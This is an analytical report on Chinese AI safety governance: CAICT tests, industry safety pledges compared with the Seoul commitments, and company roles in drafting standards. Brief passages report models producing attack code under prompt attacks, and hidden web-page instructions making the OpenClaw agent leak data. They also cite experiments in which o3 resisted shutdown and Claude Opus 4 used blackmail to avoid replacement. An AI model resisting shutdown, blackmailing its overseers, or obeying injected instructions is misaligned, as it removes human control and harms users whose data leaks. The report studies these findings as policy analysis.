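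CAICT usually publishes scores without naming the companies behind the models. For the last quarter of 2024, it tested seven language models and nine multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, against various attacks. The update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things as fact. In a later set of hallucination results, all 15 models gave false output more than 10% of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Readers can see from such figures that hallucination is widespread, but not which developer has reduced it.

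### The 2025 test of coding models

The most detailed results are for models that write code. In July 2025 CAICT released ratings for 15 of them: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model "controllable" risk (the best grade), three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk.

CAICT built the test set by turning fragments of real open-source projects into risky samples, then adding known attack methods to produce malicious requests. The set has more than 15,000 items and covers nine programming languages, 14 kinds of programming task and 13 methods of attack. In November CAICT published the full results, which cover misuse, such as writing malware, and malfunction, such as faulty code. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China summarised them.

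| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Text to code: the user describes a program in words | Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts; 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes |
| Code to code: the user asks for existing code to be rewritten | Models resisted malicious requests 53.7% of the time |
| Code to text: the user asks for an explanation of code | Models made errors, but CAICT considered the potential for misuse lower |

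The models refused less than 40% of the time against more advanced prompt attacks. CAICT warned that such models could enable large-scale cyberattacks without human operators. Such attacks are a frontier risk as well as an ordinary security problem, and the test shows that CAICT can study a frontier risk in depth.

The results list the three developers but not the rating each model received. Eleven of the 15 models were rated medium or high risk, and only six of the 15 came from DeepSeek and Zhipu, so at least five of the nine Qwen models must have received one of those ratings. The published totals do not show who developed the two high-risk models.

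All 15 models were open-source, so CAICT needed no privileged access and could have tested them without asking the developers. The test is therefore only weak evidence of cooperation, though it is good evidence of what CAICT can do on its own. Showing that the test changed anything would require a developer to report a fix, or CAICT to test later versions of the same models and publish a comparison that names them.

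### Tests that companies helped to run or write

Ant Group, the financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, took a more active part in another test, working with CAICT to examine the largest version of DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters. R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. According to ChinAI, CAICT and Ant Group found that 6% of these reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, and called this a "new type of content security risk". Users can read the steps, but a filter that checks only the final answer would miss sensitive material in them.

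The R1 test is unusual because CAICT named the model. In the same report, it said that the rate of harmful output from an unnamed model, "a domestic reasoning large model released in 2025", rose by 200% when testers tried to lure it into misbehaving. The R1 test also involved one company helping a state tester examine another company's product. Ant Group had the expertise to help, but it also develops AI models and so had a commercial interest in the subject. There is no sign that this affected the result. The risk that the partners identified concerned content rather than deception or loss of control.

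Alibaba has gone further and written a test with CAICT. *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of short factual questions about safety, based on the idea that a model's safety depends partly on whether its knowledge is accurate and complete. Nine of the 12 authors, including the lead author, worked at Alibaba, which suggests that the company did most of the work. Two others worked at CAICT and one at Nanjing University.

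Alibaba clearly worked with state researchers to draft this safety test, and had a say in what the questions covered and how to score them. But *Chinese SafetyQA* is a research paper, and nothing directly connects it to the test set that CAICT uses for its certificates. If CAICT used the questions in that set, Alibaba would have written part of the test for its own models and those of its rivals.

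### Loss of control as a medium-to-low priority

CAICT published its coding results alongside a long report on AI safety on 24 November 2025. The report proposes prioritizing risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is. Risks that are severe, likely, and already present in current systems come first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority because they are common but less serious.

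CAICT ranks loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as humans across most tasks, as a "medium-low" priority, together with the possibility that such a system becomes self-aware. It considers the potential harm very severe but ranks the risk low on the other two variables, because it thinks the event is unlikely in the near term and the technology is immature. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

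The ranking depends heavily on the choice of variables. Scoring risks by technological maturity lowers the rank of any danger from systems that do not exist yet, however grave, and scoring them by near-term likelihood lowers it again. A scheme that multiplied severity by the chance of the event over several decades could produce a different order. CAICT's scheme suits an institution that has to advise companies on what to fix this year. It also suits developers, who would otherwise face pressure to spend money on a problem that their customers do not notice. This does not mean that developers asked for it, since MIIT's wish to get AI into factories quickly could alone explain why CAICT put present faults first.

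The November report also omits the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although Yu Xiaohui had raised that danger in public. In the report, CAICT compares Chinese and foreign benchmarks. It found that they use similar methods, but that foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

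CAICT issued the November report as an institution, while the governance report of January 2026 has four authors. According to ChinAI, they are affiliated with CAICT, AIIA, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security (the police ministry). None is affiliated with an AI developer. In the acknowledgements, CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for guidance, support or assistance, along with several universities, China Mobile, China Unicom, a state-owned bank and a coal research institute. The report also presents company practices as models for others, including a Tencent tool that scans AI infrastructure for weaknesses and Ant Group's guardrails for a financial chatbot.

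These are real contributions, which probably affect the report's practical advice more than its priorities. A company whose internal procedure becomes the recommended example has an advantage over competitors that do things differently. The acknowledgements do not show whether Tencent or Alibaba commented on the draft or, if so, what CAICT did with the comments.

### Benchmark 2.0 and the new frontier tests

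AIIA unveiled the AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 at its plenary on 3 February 2026, and CAICT released it a week later. The first version covered content, resistance to attacks, and applications. The new one adds tests for AI agents and for particular sectors, such as energy, finance and transport. It also adds a frontier safety category covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

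The change was smaller than it looks. As ChinAI noted, the original 2024 benchmark already had questions about a model's appetite for power and its "inclination for anti-humanity". CAICT's 2025 publications covered only hallucination and coding. Version 2.0 brought back the 2024 topics in a more systematic form.

The public accounts of the launch do not mention any company asking for the new category. CAICT writes in its January report that benchmark work around the world responds to the needs of industry, but it cites no company that wanted tests for deception. Developers have an obvious use for content tests, which are relevant to their filings with the CAC, but no comparable use for frontier tests.

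Foreign research is a more likely source. The January report, which already includes a diagram of Benchmark 2.0, illustrates frontier risks mainly with experiments on American models. It describes a test by the US group Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in seven of 100 trials, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to avoid replacement 84% of the time. For detecting deception, CAICT cites methods from Anthropic, OpenAI and two independent groups, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. American companies therefore have the most visible influence on this part of CAICT's thinking through their published research, although they have no formal role in the process.

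Domestic politics may also have contributed, since the Party leadership had called for stronger oversight of AI safety in 2024. Adding the category also fits CAICT's advice to prepare for loss of control but treat it as a medium-low priority.

The tests that CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new framework, and *AI Safety in China #26* said it was unclear when CAICT would evaluate the full range of frontier risks. The first results of the year concerned agents that run on phones and other personal devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Until CAICT evaluates the full range of risks, Benchmark 2.0 is better evidence of what CAICT thinks is worth measuring than of what Chinese models can do or what developers have changed.

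### OpenClaw and the cloud providers

The alliance moved faster on the risks of OpenClaw, which people were already using at home and at work. OpenClaw is open-source agent software that lets a language model carry out tasks for a user, and it spread rapidly in China in early 2026. On 5 February MIIT warned through its vulnerability database of "relatively high security risks" in some versions. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team added warnings about malicious plugins and about web pages with hidden instructions that could make the software leak data.

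AIIA concentrated on cloud providers, on whose servers many people run the software. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that it began to collect the providers' best practices and carry out security tests. This was practical because a few large providers can change the default settings for many users, while it is hard to supervise everyone who installs a free program. CAICT researchers also worked with two universities to disclose a vulnerability in OpenClaw and supply a patch.

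The ministry's warning only partly explains the alliance's interest. AIIA had worked on industry standards for agents before OpenClaw became popular, and 13 companies signed its pledge on agent safety in early February. The work with cloud providers also gives companies a chance to shape a future specification. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei all sell cloud services and were vice-chairs of the alliance in 2019. If AIIA turned the practices it collected into a specification, the firms that had supplied them would find it easy to comply, while smaller competitors might not. So far, the record shows companies supplying information and undergoing tests.

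### A voice for industry or an arm of the ministry

AIIA can be seen as a way for industry to communicate with the state. Companies make up most of the membership, meet officials at plenaries, and contribute to reports and tests. In 2025 the alliance published 58 technical specifications, which CAICT could hardly have produced without engineers from member companies. SESEC expects the alliance to reduce "understanding gaps" between industry and MIIT, which implies that information goes both ways.

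The other reading is that the ministry uses AIIA to steer companies. Government bodies supervised its founding, CAICT runs it, and a former vice minister chairs its strategic committee. Luong and Arnold give an example from outside safety, in which the alliance argued that authoritative third-party platforms such as itself should lead the standardisation of AI chips, rather than private companies developing their own standards. An ordinary trade association would rarely argue for taking such work away from its members.

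The evidence on the choice of subjects favours the second reading. The alliance's priorities closely follow those that MIIT officials announce, and no public document shows a developer adding a safety topic to the alliance's agenda or removing one. Companies have more influence over methods. Alibaba helped to write a benchmark, Ant Group helped to test R1, and cloud providers supply the practices that AIIA recommends. MIIT seems to want this kind of help. BIIA's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* reports that another research centre under the ministry has openly recruited companies and experts to build a separate safety benchmark with it. The centre thought existing frameworks inadequate, so CAICT may also face competition from within its own ministry.

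CAICT would often behave the same way under either reading, because MIIT and the developers both want AI to spread. For example, CAICT's January report describes unsolved safety problems as a serious obstacle to the technology's benefits, which a company could also have written. The ministry's and the developers' interests are more likely to differ over what to publish. CAICT did not name the two coding models it rated a high risk, though naming them would help customers and researchers and hurt the models' developers. It may have withheld the names to keep companies willing to register for its tests, or because the ministry did not want to embarrass Chinese developers whose models compete abroad.

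## The AI Safety Commitments and what signatories have done

CAICT usually withholds the names of the companies whose models it tests, but the main safety pledge it organises, the AI Safety Commitments, has a public list of signatories. Seventeen companies endorsed the pledge through AIIA on 24 December 2024. CAICT then asked them how they were carrying it out, revised the text and added more companies. Further pledges on AI agents followed in 2026. All these pledges are voluntary, and there is little public evidence that any company has changed how it builds or releases models because of them.

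### The six commitments of December 2024

In the text published by the China AI Industry Alliance (2024), signatories describe the pledge as industry self-regulation, adopt it as their code of conduct and accept oversight by "all stakeholders". They make six promises:

1. Safety teams. Each company appoints a leader responsible for safety, sets up specialised teams to assess risks, and manages risk from development through to deployment. It sets its own "safety risk baselines" and takes "appropriate" precautions when it releases open-source models.
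2. Model testing. Before it releases or updates a model, the company has experts attack it to find weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
3. Data security. The company looks for "poisoned" training data, which someone has tampered with to corrupt a model. It encrypts business data and prevents its models from revealing trade secrets or users' private information.
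4. Infrastructure security. The company monitors the hardware and software that its models run on, stages attacks on its own systems, and prepares an emergency plan that assigns responsibilities.
5. Transparency. The company discloses its safety practices and tells the public what its models can do, where they are suitable and what their limits are. It can describe the risks in model documentation or service agreements.
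6. Frontier safety research. The company studies the risks of new applications, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and in embodied AI, such as robots. It shares its findings and develops AI that helps with social problems.

Much of what the signatories committed to is ordinary good practice for a large software company. Two of the six commitments concern data and infrastructure, which any company that stores customers' information already has to protect. The transparency commitment is the easiest to check, because outsiders can see whether a company has published its models' limitations.

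The testing commitment has larger gaps. Companies do not promise to publish test results, let outsiders test their models or delay a release after a bad result. Its priorities for large models cover reliability in a hospital or a bank, not whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A company could meet the wording of the commitment by testing a model only for errors in medical and legal advice.

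The "baselines" in the commitment on safety teams could have filled part of the gap, but each company sets its own. In the Chinese text, the baselines have to "fit actual needs", which CAICT translates as "realistic". Companies do not have to publish their baselines or explain how they chose them.

### Who signed and who did not

The signatories include most of China's best-known developers, along with companies for which language models are only a small part of the business.

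| Type of company | Signatories in December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Internet, finance and cloud companies | Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Tencent, Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business) |
| Start-ups that develop language models | DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu, 01.AI |
| Older AI companies | Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime |
| Telecoms companies | China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary, Huawei |
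| Cybersecurity companies | 360 |

Concordia AI called the pledge the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken. DeepSeek's signature turned out to be the most significant. The company was little known abroad when it signed, but a month later its R1 model made it the most closely watched AI developer in China.

Three developers of large language models, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Baichuan, are missing from the list. Moonshot's absence is the most notable, because by January 2025 it had released a reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's o1. The reasons are unknown. The companies may have refused, or AIIA may not have asked them. StepFun's absence is unlikely to be due to its leaders' lack of concern about AI safety, since its co-founder Zhu Yibo signed the scientists' statement in Shanghai in July 2025.

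By late July 2025, five more companies had joined, according to Concordia AI. Honor and Vivo make phones, ZTE makes telecoms equipment, and Sangfor and Qi An-Xin sell cybersecurity products. They brought the total to 22, but none was one of the frontier model developers missing from the list. They do have a stake in how companies deploy AI on phones and networks, which became the main subject of the later pledges.

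The list also has diplomatic value. According to China Daily, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, mentions the voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. China can therefore point to an industry pledge in international discussions without showing how each company has carried it out.

### What the July 2025 revision changed

On 26 July 2025, Yu Xiaohui of CAICT and representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID released the 2025 Commitments Framework at CnAISDA's plenary in Shanghai. It kept the first five commitments, changed the sixth and added a seventh.

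| Commitment | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Six: frontier safety | Research into the risks of new applications, naming bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and embodied AI | Research plus prevention of risks in "frontier fields", with a focus on misuse in high-risk scenarios; no mention of agents or embodied AI |
| Seven: international cooperation | None | Take part in global dialogues, share experience of managing risks, improve public knowledge and skills, and help to narrow the AI divide |

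Concordia AI thinks the new version puts slightly more emphasis on frontier safety, but notes that it does not define frontier risks. The added duty to prevent risks, not only study them, supports this reading. However, the revision also removed the phrase "uncontrollable elements", the closest the original came to mentioning loss of control. The new wording concerns people who misuse AI, so the sixth commitment is now stronger on misuse but weaker on systems that behave in unintended ways.

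No company is known to have asked for this change, which fits Yu's warning about misuse at the same plenary. The seventh commitment matches CnAISDA's purpose. CAICT and its partners could have made both changes without developers asking for them.

In the preamble, "members of China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA)" launch the commitments "through industry self-regulation", with CAICT leading the work. This is odd for a company pledge, because none of those members is a company. Read literally, the preamble commits universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks to regulating themselves as an industry. But the promises only make sense for companies, and the English version of the first commitment refers to risk assessments "within the enterprise".

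Most of the confusion arises because CAICT has roles in both CnAISDA and AIIA, so it could take a text from AIIA and launch it on CnAISDA's behalf. In its announcement, CAICT described the revision as expressing the determination of "Chinese industry" to work with other countries. The Chinese and English versions also seem to be written for different audiences, since the pledge is a way to gain the trust of "society" in the Chinese and of "the international community" in the English.

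### How the Seoul commitments differ

Seven months before the Chinese pledge, companies from several countries made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. The 16 initial signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Zhipu, according to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments apply only to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available.

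The commitments are based on risk thresholds, which are levels of severe risk that a company considers intolerable unless the risk can be reduced. Each company sets its thresholds, explains its choice and gives examples of situations that would cross them. It then tests how close its models come to the thresholds and acts to lower the risk. If the remaining risk is too high, it must not develop or deploy the model.

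| Subject | Chinese AI Safety Commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A safety leader and specialised teams | Assigned roles and enough resources to keep the commitments |
| Limits on risk | Baselines that each company sets for itself | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples |
| Risk above the limit | Procedures for identifying and reducing risks | No development or deployment if the company cannot bring the risk below the threshold |
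| Testing | Red-teaming before a release or update | Assessment before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training; internal and external red-teaming |
| Outside scrutiny | General oversight by stakeholders | An account of any role that outsiders play; more detail for trusted parties such as the home government |
| Data and infrastructure | Detailed duties on data, privacy, networks and emergencies | Protection of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against hackers and insiders |
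| Open-source models | "Appropriate" safety measures | No separate clause |
| Publication | Safety practices and model limitations | A safety framework on severe risks by the Paris summit of February 2025 |

Suppose Company X, the invented developer from earlier, finds that its new model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. Under the Seoul commitments, it should already have set thresholds that establish whether this risk is intolerable. If it is, the company has to fix the problem or withhold the model. The Chinese pledge requires a procedure for dealing with the risk, but that procedure could allow the company to release the model with a warning in the service agreement.

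Researchers have tended to stress the similarities. AI Frontiers describes the Chinese pledge as closely mirroring the Seoul commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found some identical wording and concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly. Both texts include promises about red-teaming, transparency, safety research and internal responsibility. But Singer also noted that red lines for frontier risks are fundamental to the Seoul commitments and missing from the Chinese pledge. This difference matters more than the shared wording, because the red lines are the part that could stop a release.

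Singer suggests that the Chinese government may have seen red lines as too restrictive at a time when it wanted to show support for AI, after its harsh treatment of technology companies during the pandemic. The omission also suited developers, who avoided a promise that could have prevented them from releasing a product. Both explanations are plausible even if developers never lobbied against thresholds. Similarly, the clause on open-source models matters to DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish their models, but it requires so little of them that it must have been easy to agree on.

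The Seoul promise not to deploy models that cross risk thresholds is weaker in practice than it sounds, because each company writes its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them. Governments may contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate", but no one can punish a company that sets them too high or ignores them. Outsiders can still compare a company's later behaviour with its published thresholds, and the Chinese pledge provides nothing equivalent.

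### Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* highlighted that companies "including from China and the UAE" had promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. According to Singer, the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, so a lack of invitations does not fully explain why only one signed. He thinks the others may still have been interested.

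MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 7 February 2025, together with the American companies Nvidia and Magic AI (MLex, 2025). The update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) confirms that the list of signatories grew that day. Signatories were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, which began three days later, so the two Chinese companies could have met the deadline only if their frameworks were almost ready when they joined.

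Sources disagree about whether Zhipu has published a safety framework. In late 2025, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. But a November 2025 scorecard by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, lists Zhipu's framework as published, with implementation "in progress". The scorecard uses the company's international name, Z.ai.

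The two accounts may use different standards, since a company can publish a framework without fulfilling everything it promised in Seoul. Zhipu may also have published its framework after AI Frontiers did its research. The scorecard is more recent and assesses Zhipu individually, so Zhipu probably has some framework. The scorecard is weaker evidence of what Zhipu has done in practice, because the institute relied partly on companies' own survey answers. It also does not establish whether Zhipu's framework contains thresholds that could block a release.

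MiniMax and 01.AI do not appear in the scorecard, and there is no comparable evidence that either has published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed the Seoul commitments. All five American developers in the scorecard had signed them and published frameworks, although the institute could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had carried them out. American developers were therefore ahead in publishing frameworks, but the evidence on their conduct was also incomplete.

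Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the most detailed Chinese framework with thresholds of this kind. Developers can use it as a guide, but its publication does not fulfil any company's commitment.

### What signatories told CAICT

Within weeks, CAICT began to follow up by asking signatories for details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests. According to Concordia AI, CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risks, and cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The two companies use these policies to decide which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable, and both policies contain the kind of thresholds missing from CAICT's own pledge.

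In July 2025, CAICT and AIIA launched a website with brief summaries of 43 common practices for carrying out the six original commitments. Concordia AI found the summaries relatively generic, with little detail about what individual companies did. They show that CAICT had gathered and sorted information on company practices, but outsiders cannot use them to check whether Baidu has a safety leader or how Tencent tests its models.

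CAICT may know much more than it has published. A company might willingly describe its safety team to a ministry think tank but not want competitors to read the description. Even private reports could influence behaviour, since a company with no safety team would have to admit this to CAICT or mislead it. However, a practice a company reported in March 2025 may well have existed before it signed in December 2024. To show that the pledge had an effect, CAICT would have to ask the same companies again and publish what had changed.

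CAICT said in July 2025 that it would work with signatories to implement the revised pledge through disclosure and "testing and verification". Verification would be a major step, because the process had until then relied on companies' own reports. CAICT's published model tests do not show whether signatories have kept their promises, because the results are anonymous and readers cannot match them to companies.

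### Whether DeepSeek refused a second round

The available evidence suggests that there was no second round of signing, although AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from one in July 2025. If DeepSeek had refused to renew its pledge, this would be one of the few clear signs of a Chinese developer resisting a safety initiative.

The text that CAICT released in July does not list company signatories, since CnAISDA's members launched it in their own name. In its announcement, CAICT treated the existing signatories as the companies that would carry out the revised pledge, and did not mention a new round of signing. Concordia AI's description of the commitments website also suggests that there was no new round. Concordia AI counted five companies that had joined "the original group of 17", which includes DeepSeek, and the practices on the site concerned the six commitments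 of 2024, not the seven of 2025.

AI Frontiers did not identify a list that omitted DeepSeek. It may have had other information, such as which companies attended the launch, but absence from an event would be weaker evidence than a refusal to sign. Most likely, DeepSeek remained a signatory of the original pledge and, like the other companies, had no separate document to sign that July.

It is still unclear whether DeepSeek accepts the revised text. A company that promised in 2024 to study the risks of agents has not necessarily promised to take part in international dialogues. CAICT appears to assume that the original signatories accept the changes, but DeepSeek has not publicly confirmed that it does.

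### Signs of action by individual companies

DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. If so, it takes these risks seriously enough to spend money measuring them, which goes beyond the 2024 testing commitment. But outsiders cannot tell how demanding the tests were or whether DeepSeek changed a model in response. The sixth commitment includes sharing research findings with the public, so unpublished tests would only partly fulfil it.

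In 2026, ByteDance reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, alongside Seed, which develops its models, and Douyin, its Chinese video platform. The department's head, Wang Yinglei, is a former TikTok executive who oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming, according to TechNode.

The department appears to provide the specialised team and the leader with authority that the first commitment requires, but its reported work is mostly finding, cleaning and generating training data and checking its quality. This work can make models safer, for example by removing harmful material, but it also makes them better products. The department grew out of a global data team that ByteDance set up in 2023, before the pledge existed, so it is weak evidence that the pledge changed anything, even if it now helps ByteDance to meet it.

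When Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares, they also had to describe the risks to their businesses, including safety risks, to investors. These documents are more reliable than press releases because companies have legal reasons to be careful in them. But they are meant to warn investors about possible losses, so a company can list harmful output or new regulation as a business risk without disclosing how it tests its models or when it would withhold one.

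None of these cases shows a signatory delaying a release, withdrawing a model or adding a safeguard because of the pledge, though companies may have done so privately. The commitments also overlap with legal duties and with what business customers expect, so even a clear improvement in data security would be hard to attribute to the pledge. The best evidence would be a company that began to keep a promise only after signing, where no law or customer required it, such as a promise to publish research on the risks of agents.

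### From general pledges to agent pledges

In 2026 the organisers of company pledges turned to AI agents, which the July 2025 revision had dropped from the sixth commitment. In early February, 13 companies signed the first of these pledges, the AIIA pledge on agent safety, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. The pledge came before most of the official warnings about OpenClaw, so it was not simply a reaction to them.

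The alliance routinely announces initiatives of this kind. At its plenary that same week, it announced a joint initiative on "green" AI, which aims to reduce the environmental burden of computing (SESEC, 2026). Announcing a pledge requires little of the alliance and its members, which is a reason to judge pledges by what signatories do afterward.

The next pact, in July 2026, dealt with personal data. Two committees of the Internet Society of China, an industry association, issued it at a forum in Beijing. The 31 initial signatories included Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's Volcano Engine, according to TechNode. Agents often need access to messages, calendars or payment accounts, so they can collect much more personal information than a chatbot that only answers questions.

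CAICT was involved again, although AIIA did not issue the pact. According to *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 连尚集团等31家企业为首批签署方* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), CAICT's chief engineer, Wei Ran, explained the pact's main points at the forum, saying that companies should control risks at every stage of collecting, storing and processing data. The chief executive of one signatory, the internet company LinkSure, made a specific promise about future work, to build a system that protects personal data over an agent's whole life cycle.

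A broader pact on developing agents followed on 4 November 2026, at the World Internet Conference's summit in Wuzhen. Four of its eight measures mainly protect users and the public: a system for establishing trust between agents, better security, stronger governance and the protection of users' rights. The other four mainly promote the technology through shared infrastructure, interoperability (the ability of different companies' agents to work together), wider use across industries and broad access.

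The agent pacts are narrower than the 2024 pledge and in some ways more practical. A regulator or customer can more easily check whether an agent asks permission before reading a user's messages than whether a company's risk baseline is "realistic". But neither the July nor the November pact appears, from its published contents, to include a threshold at which companies would stop developing or deploying an agent.

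### Who drafted the pledges

The organisers have disclosed much more about who signed the pledges than about who wrote them.

| Text | Issued or launched by | Known drafters | Companies involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | AIIA | Not disclosed | 17 signatories, later 22 |
| 2025 Commitments Framework, July 2025 | CnAISDA's members, led by CAICT | Not disclosed | No separate list of signatories |
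| Agent safety pledge, February 2026 | AIIA | Not disclosed | 13 signatories |
| Agent personal data pact, July 2026 | Two committees of the Internet Society of China | Not disclosed | 31 initial signatories |
| Agent development pact, November 2026 | CAICT and companies, organised by the China Federation of Internet Societies | CAICT and companies | 20 founding organisations, including CAICT |

CAICT is the most likely main author of the 2024 pledge. It collected the signatories' reports and led the revision. The similarities with the Seoul text also suggest that the drafters adapted an existing document. Companies may have commented on the draft, and a large company could have made its signature conditional on a change, but no draft or record of comments is publicly known. By contrast, the alliance published a draft of its 2019 pledge for comment.

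The November 2026 pact is the exception, because CAICT, Tencent, Ant Group, Alibaba, Douyin and others drafted it together. It is the clearest evidence that companies help to write Chinese safety pledges. The longer list in 凤凰网's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) also names Huawei, Baidu, the phone makers Honor, OPPO and Xiaomi, and the security companies 360, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, but not DeepSeek, Zhipu or MiniMax. Most of the named companies sell devices, platforms or security products on which agents will run.

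Government agencies decided that there should be self-regulation of agents, and companies helped CAICT work out what it should involve. On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued joint guidelines on the use and development of agents (马, 2026, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*). The pact carries out a section of the guidelines that calls for stronger self-discipline in the industry.

The companies had real choices to make in that task. Phone makers want their agents to operate other companies' apps, while the owners of those apps may want to limit this to protect their data and advertising income. The measures on interoperability and user rights affect both sides. Only the finished measures are public, so it is unclear whether the phone makers or app owners such as Tencent and Alibaba got what they wanted.

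Companies also have a reason to care about the wording of pledges that nobody enforces. According to Singer, recommendations and a pledge from AIIA working groups in 2019 and 2020 formed the basis for China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the safety pledges also become the basis for law, a company that keeps a strict clause out of a voluntary pledge may avoid a legal obligation a few years later.

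## Companies in the drafting of AI standards and rules

Unlike most of the company pledges, Chinese standards name the organisations that drafted them. Some standards also affect whether a company can launch a product. This makes standards the best source for studying companies' influence on binding requirements, although the published record does not show what each company asked for.

### How a national standard is made

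A national standard begins as a proposal, usually from the technical committee responsible for the subject. Once the standards authorities approve the project, a drafting group writes a text, the committee publishes it for comment, and experts review the revised version. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) then issue the standard.

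Companies can join a committee's working group, volunteer for a drafting group or comment on a published draft. TC260 sometimes recruits drafters openly. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports a September 2025 call for organisations to help write a standard on grading AI risks.

Standards numbered "GB" are mandatory, and those numbered "GB/T" are recommended. SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) is mandatory and took effect in September 2025. The main standard for generative AI services is only recommended, but according to its introduction, it supports the filing that the CAC requires before a service launches.

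### The 41 organisations behind one standard

That standard is SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025). TC260 proposed and administers it. The foreword names 41 drafting organisations, 23 of them companies.

| Type | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 23 | Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, MiniMax, 01.AI, Ant Group, OPPO, China Mobile |
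| State-backed institutes and laboratories | 10 | China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), the national cybersecurity emergency team (CNCERT), a police ministry research institute |
| Universities | 8 | Zhejiang, Fudan, Peking, Tsinghua |

Companies were thus a majority, but their interests differed. The 23 include a chip designer (Enflame), a property platform (Beike), several cybersecurity firms and two state-owned telecoms businesses. Tencent, ByteDance and Zhipu do not appear under their own names, so a leading developer evidently does not need to be on the list.

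The first six organisations listed are all state bodies or universities, with CESI and CNCERT at the top. Baidu, the first company, is seventh. The order of such lists usually roughly reflects who contributed most, which suggests that state institutes led the work. The foreword also names more than 80 individual drafters but not their employers, so outsiders cannot count how many worked for companies.

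Company engineers probably contributed most where the drafters needed practical knowledge. For example, the section on models that run on a user's own device requires a built-in filter for generated content and regular updates to the filter's keyword list whenever the device is online. OPPO and Lenovo, which make such devices, were among the drafters.

### What changed between the drafts

The text took about a year and a half to write. TC260 released a preliminary draft in October 2023 and a technical document in February 2024. A draft national standard followed in May 2024, and SAMR and SAC issued the final version in April 2025.

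The final standard dropped a requirement to assess supply chain security for the hardware underlying Chinese models. CSET noted that the technical document, unlike the preliminary draft, had included this requirement. Developers still have to audit their software frameworks and code. Those that relied on foreign chips had a reason to want the hardware requirement removed, while Enflame and Huawei, which sell Chinese chips, may have wanted to keep it. The earlier and later versions are public, but there is no public record of who asked for the change.

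Other requirements became more detailed. CSET observes in its introduction to SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), an English translation of the final standard, that the final version has much more on best practices than the earlier draft, including procedures to prevent the use of personal information and copyrighted works as training data without permission. More detailed duties usually mean more paperwork, so the companies in the drafting group either accepted the extra work or failed to prevent it.

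The drafters also made some provisions optional. For example, a company that offers a chatbot should disclose which underlying model it uses, but it can still pass under the assessment guide if it keeps this private. This helps companies that build products on a competitor's model, though that alone does not show whether any of them requested it.

### WG9 and its agenda for 2026

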